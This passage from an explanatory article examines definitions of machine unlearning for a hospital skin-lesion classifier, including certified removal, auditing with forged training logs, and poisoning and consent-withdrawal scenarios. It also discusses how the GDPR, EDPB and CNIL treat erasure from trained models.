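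When $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, this is exact unlearning. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, defines unlearning for one fixed dataset and forget set. A procedure could therefore meet the definition when forgetting a typical mole but fail it when forgetting an unusual melanoma.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set a stricter standard. Their $\varepsilon$-certified removal requires

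$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P_U(T)}{P_R(T)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every $T$, every possible dataset and every example in it. A looser version adds $\delta$ as above. Nobody can test every possible dataset, so in practice this standard calls for a mathematical proof.

Guo and colleagues also show that weights close to the retrained ones can still reveal a deleted example. In the case they describe, each training example has an input feature of its own, and the model's weight on that feature is nonzero only if the example was in the training data. A removal procedure that shrinks this weight to a tiny nonzero value produces almost the same weights as retraining, but anyone who reads the weight can tell that the model was trained on the example.

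### Frozen, private and jointly trained encoders

If the encoder was frozen before the photograph arrived, deleting an exemplar unit meets all three standards with $\varepsilon=0$. Guo and colleagues likewise call removal from nearest-neighbour classifiers trivial. Deletion still meets the standards if the encoder is a public one that had already trained on a copy of the photograph, because $A$ begins with the finished encoder.

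A differentially private encoder doesn't normally give exact equality, but it meets the other two standards for a limited number of deletions. Guo and colleagues prove that the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the encoder's $\varepsilon$ and that of the removal procedure for the layer above it. An exemplar memory adds nothing to this sum. Guo and colleagues tested a private encoder with a linear layer that allowed ten removals, using photographed house numbers. At $\varepsilon\approx 0.1$ it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network that was private throughout.

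With a jointly trained encoder, deletion can fail the definitions by the largest possible margin. In the three-point example, the encoder weight is always 5/14 after deletion and 1 after retraining. If $T$ is the set of classifiers with encoder weight 1, then $P_R(T)=1$ and $P_U(T)=0$. The first inequality then holds only if $\delta=1$, which would permit any difference between the two distributions.

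Real training is random, so the two distributions overlap, but nobody has proved by how much. The accuracies that Laguna and colleagues measured give a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. If the inequalities hold for every deleted image, they also hold for the average over images. After deletion, Direct Key mislabelled 0.7% of the deleted DermaMNIST images, while its retrained reference mislabelled 19.9%. If $\delta$ is negligible, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least $0.199/0.007$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.3. For MUNKEY, the corresponding error rates of 15.9% and 19.9% give a limit of only about 0.2. Both limits are based on three training runs. The true $\varepsilon$ could be much larger, because the inequalities must hold for all behaviour, not only correct labelling.

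### How certified removal works

Guo and colleagues developed their removal procedure for linear classifiers:

1. During training, the program adds a random linear term to the loss, which shifts the final weights by an unpredictable amount.
2. When someone withdraws an example, the program takes one Newton step. It divides the example's gradient by the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data and moves the weights by the result.
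3. The new weights are usually not quite at the minimum for the remaining data. The program calculates an upper bound on the gradient that is left over, since its direction could reveal the deleted example. The random term from the first step hides a leftover gradient up to a certain size.
4. The program adds up these bounds over successive deletions. Once the total exceeds what the random term can hide, it retrains from scratch.

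For least squares, the Newton step is exact and the random term is unnecessary. In the three-point example, the third example's gradient is 45/14 and the Hessian of the other two is 5, so the step is $45/70\approx 0.643$. This moves the encoder weight from 5/14 to exactly 1, whereas the influence function's step was 0.230. If the hospital in this example deletes the unit, takes the Newton step and recomputes the stored vectors, it gets the same classifier as it would by retraining.

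Guo and colleagues also put a removable linear layer on a public encoder and trained it on a million photographs of scenes. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the layer could handle more than 10,000 removals at $\varepsilon=1$ before it needed retraining. Among handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones required the largest removal steps. The method doesn't extend to an ordinary deep encoder because its loss is not convex. Georgiev and colleagues note that guarantees for non-convex models require altered training or stylized conditions, and that most research only tests empirically how close the result is to a retrained model.

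### Does only retraining count?

One view is that only retraining, or a procedure with the same result, counts as unlearning. Ginart and colleagues say that for many standard models retraining is the only way to remove someone's data completely. According to *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), simply removing a record from a database "may not accomplish much", and the goal should be to remove or strictly limit its influence on every part of the system. By this standard, a hospital that deletes a unit but keeps the jointly trained encoder has not unlearned the photograph.

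A hospital of this size could retrain overnight after every deletion request. Laguna and colleagues report that one pass through DermaMNIST takes 25.9 seconds when they train MUNKEY, so 100 passes would take about 43 minutes. The usual objection to retraining, that it takes too much computing time, is therefore weak here. It is much stronger for an encoder that trains for weeks.

A better objection is that a classifier can contain nothing from the photograph and still not match the retrained one. Suppose the hospital discards its encoder after the withdrawal, installs a public one and rebuilds the memory from the retained photographs. The new classifier contains nothing from the withdrawn photograph, but it differs from what $A$ would have produced, so it doesn't meet the definition of Guo and colleagues. It does meet the one in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), which allows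 comparison with any algorithm that has no access to the forget set. That seems the better definition for a patient who wants her photograph removed from the classifier and doesn't care which encoder replaces the old one.

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the standard definition of unlearning can be stricter than necessary, because it protects against the most knowledgeable attacker possible. Its alternative definition is based on what the system actually stores. This doesn't help a hospital that keeps a jointly trained encoder, because the encoder's weights are part of what the hospital stores.

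### Is measured closeness enough?

Laguna and colleagues take a more permissive position, claiming only approximate unlearning without a formal guarantee. They use membership inference as a proxy for what remains. They write that after deletion the model is "incapable of retrieving the specific tokens" of the deleted images, a description that covers the memory but not the jointly trained backbone.

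Without a stated tolerance, "approximate" excludes very little. Direct Key would also qualify if an average gap of 8.2 points from its retrained reference counted as approximate. *Position* avoids this problem by stating a tolerance, and the organizers of the unlearning competition fixed $\delta$ at a small value and computed $\varepsilon$ for each method. A hospital could do the same, setting a limit before it sees the results. But tests give only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, so the hospital could claim at most that certain tests found no difference above its limit.

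The patient would also have to trust the hospital's measurements. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on retraining are "generally not auditable" and proposes replacing the unknown retrained model with a statistical test of independence.

### Why a finished model cannot prove its own history

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that inspecting a model's weights cannot settle whether it has unlearned an example. Suppose an auditor asks the hospital for a training log with the weights before and after every update and the batch of images used for each one. The auditor repeats each update and checks that it produces the recorded weights, allowing for small errors because different hardware gives slightly different results.

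A dishonest hospital can keep its old model and forge the log. For each batch that contained the withdrawn photograph, it finds a batch in the retain set with almost the same average gradient and logs that one instead. Every update still passes the check. Thudi and colleagues prove that these substitute batches exist under realistic assumptions, and they produced forged logs for standard models and datasets. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for a procedure, and that even with a certified method, someone must verify that the owner ran it.

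Thudi and colleagues also conclude that forging invalidates approximate unlearning, which claims too much. Forging shows that a particular set of weights could have come from other data, but not that the photograph had no influence. In the earlier example, the deletion-only model was right about the photograph in 90% of runs and the retrained reference in 75%. The hospital could forge a log for every deletion-only model, but this gap would remain, because retraining draws its batches at random and the forger selects them. Thudi and colleagues reply that the owner could adjust the sampling until the two distributions match, but the comparison would then be with a training procedure the hospital doesn't use.

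Their argument is much stronger against a claim about one finished model, which is what a patient or regulator usually faces. It is also a reason to prefer a frozen encoder. If the hospital publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the encoder before collecting any photographs, an auditor can later confirm that the weights haven't changed. The auditor can then run the retained photographs through the encoder and look for stored vectors that match none of them. With a jointly trained encoder, the auditor would need to supervise the retraining or obtain a cryptographic proof of it. Thudi and colleagues consider such verifiable computation promising.

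### Four reasons to remove a photograph

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that the right method depends on the aim. Writing mainly about generative models, they distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing certain outputs, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A network retrained without the patient's photograph may still recognize her melanoma, while suppressing that output may leave the photograph's influence in place. Guo and colleagues similarly call certified removal a very strong notion and accept that weaker ones may satisfy a data owner.

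If the patient withdraws consent to the use of her photograph, everything that remains of it in the classifier after the deletion matters, including what helps other patients and what no attack can detect. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may then be irrelevant, and that inferences about her may be unobjectionable if they rest on data from people who did consent. If she mainly fears exposure instead, the hospital should test how well an attacker can tell that she was in the data, and a small certified $\varepsilon$ would address most of her concern.

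Suppose the hospital has labeled a photograph of a harmless mole as melanoma. The hospital is entitled to keep the photograph, so the proper comparison is a network trained on the same photograph with the correct label, rather than one trained without it.

The three-point example shows how much this matters. Let the label of the third example, (3, 0), be an error for 3. These are the outputs at $x=3$:

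| Classifier | Output at $x=3$ |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong label | 0.952 |
| Third exemplar deleted | 1.595 |
| Retrained without the third example | 1.953 |
| Stored label corrected, old encoder kept | 2.161 |
| Retrained with the corrected label | 2.708 |

Correcting the stored label comes closer to the goal than exact unlearning does. The distortion in the encoder remains after the correction, and the hospital should look for it in the diagnoses of similar moles. Whether an attacker can detect the photograph is irrelevant here. Guo and colleagues accept that, for correcting labels, it is enough for the weights to be close to the best ones, without any guarantee that the models are indistinguishable.

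An attacker might poison the training set by adding photographs of melanomas with a small coloured sticker and labelling them as moles, so that the network later calls any lesion with such a sticker harmless. Deleting the units removes the stored examples, but the encoder may still associate the sticker with moles. The resulting errors would appear on other images, so testing the deleted photographs could miss them. The hospital should put the sticker on clean photographs of melanomas and count how many the classifier now calls moles.

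Matching a retrained model is not a safe target in this case either. If the hospital finds only 15 of 20 poisoned images, a model retrained without those 15 still learns from the other five and may have the same flaw. Removing more than the known images is sensible here, although it would be excessive after an ordinary withdrawal.

If the hospital licensed photographs from an archive for three years, the contract determines what it must delete when the licence expires. A contract that covers only copies would require the hospital to delete the files and perhaps the stored vectors. One that covers anything derived from the photographs could also cover the encoder, in which case the whole residual matters, even if it is useful or undetectable.

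Copyright law is less relevant to a classifier than to an image generator, because the classifier outputs a diagnosis, which doesn't resemble a photograph. Bogen and colleagues reported that US courts had so far rejected claims that generative models are themselves derivative works of their training data. The hospital might still want to check whether anyone can reconstruct a licensed photograph from the weights.

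### What the law requires

In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists among these grounds unlawful processing, and withdrawn consent if the organisation has no other lawful basis for using the data. Exceptions include certain research purposes, which a hospital might invoke.

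Article 17 concerns personal data and doesn't mention trained models. Machine learning researchers often assume that it covers models too, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as "still very much up for debate". The answer depends largely on whether a model itself contains personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which works for consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators should judge this case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

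This test concerns what someone could extract, not residual influence, which is what the photograph changed. The patient's photograph might slightly shift the encoder's boundary between moles and melanomas without giving anyone a way to learn anything about her. The encoder would then fail exact unlearning but could pass as anonymous. Before the deletion, the hospital would struggle to call the whole classifier anonymous, because an exemplar unit in its memory holds a vector computed from one patient's photograph, together with her diagnosis.

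The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If the developer then makes the model truly anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to that operation. If the model still contains personal data, the consequences depend on the case. The patient's situation is different because she had consented when the hospital trained its network, and these scenarios don't directly address a later withdrawal of consent.

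France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published more practical recommendations in 2025. According to the CNIL's *AI and GDPR*, an organisation must inform people if a model trained on their data may memorize it. Hunton's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDPR*, a law firm's summary, adds that people can exercise their rights over both the training data and the model, unless the model is anonymous in the EDPB's sense. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a trade-press report, says that retraining is the typical solution and that an organisation can retrain periodically to answer several requests at once.

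With a jointly trained encoder, the hospital could therefore delete the unit on the day of the request, which ends the direct vote, and remove the rest of the example's influence at the next scheduled retraining. The recommendations don't specify how long the hospital may wait to retrain, and "without undue delay" doesn't set a number of days.

Courts and regulators have differed in how much removal they require. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. In algorithmic disgorgement, by contrast, a regulator seeks the deletion of an entire model, for example because its developer collected the data improperly. Deleting a unit would not satisfy such an order. If the classifier uses a frozen public encoder, it is unclear whether "the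 model" would include the encoder, which learned nothing from the disputed photographs.

None of these texts sets a threshold, whether an $\varepsilon$, an attack AUC or another measure, below which a trace is insignificant. Bogen and colleagues leave policymakers and regulators to decide whether approximate removal can replace exact removal.

It is also unsettled how far a hospital can limit its duties by warning patients in advance. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* says that an organisation need not keep identifying data only so that people can withdraw consent later, provided they knew and agreed, for instance after learning that erasure from the model would be impossible. That excuses the hospital from keeping a list of names, but not clearly from deleting a photograph it can still find. With an exemplar memory, the hospital can easily find the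 photograph if the patient brings her own copy.
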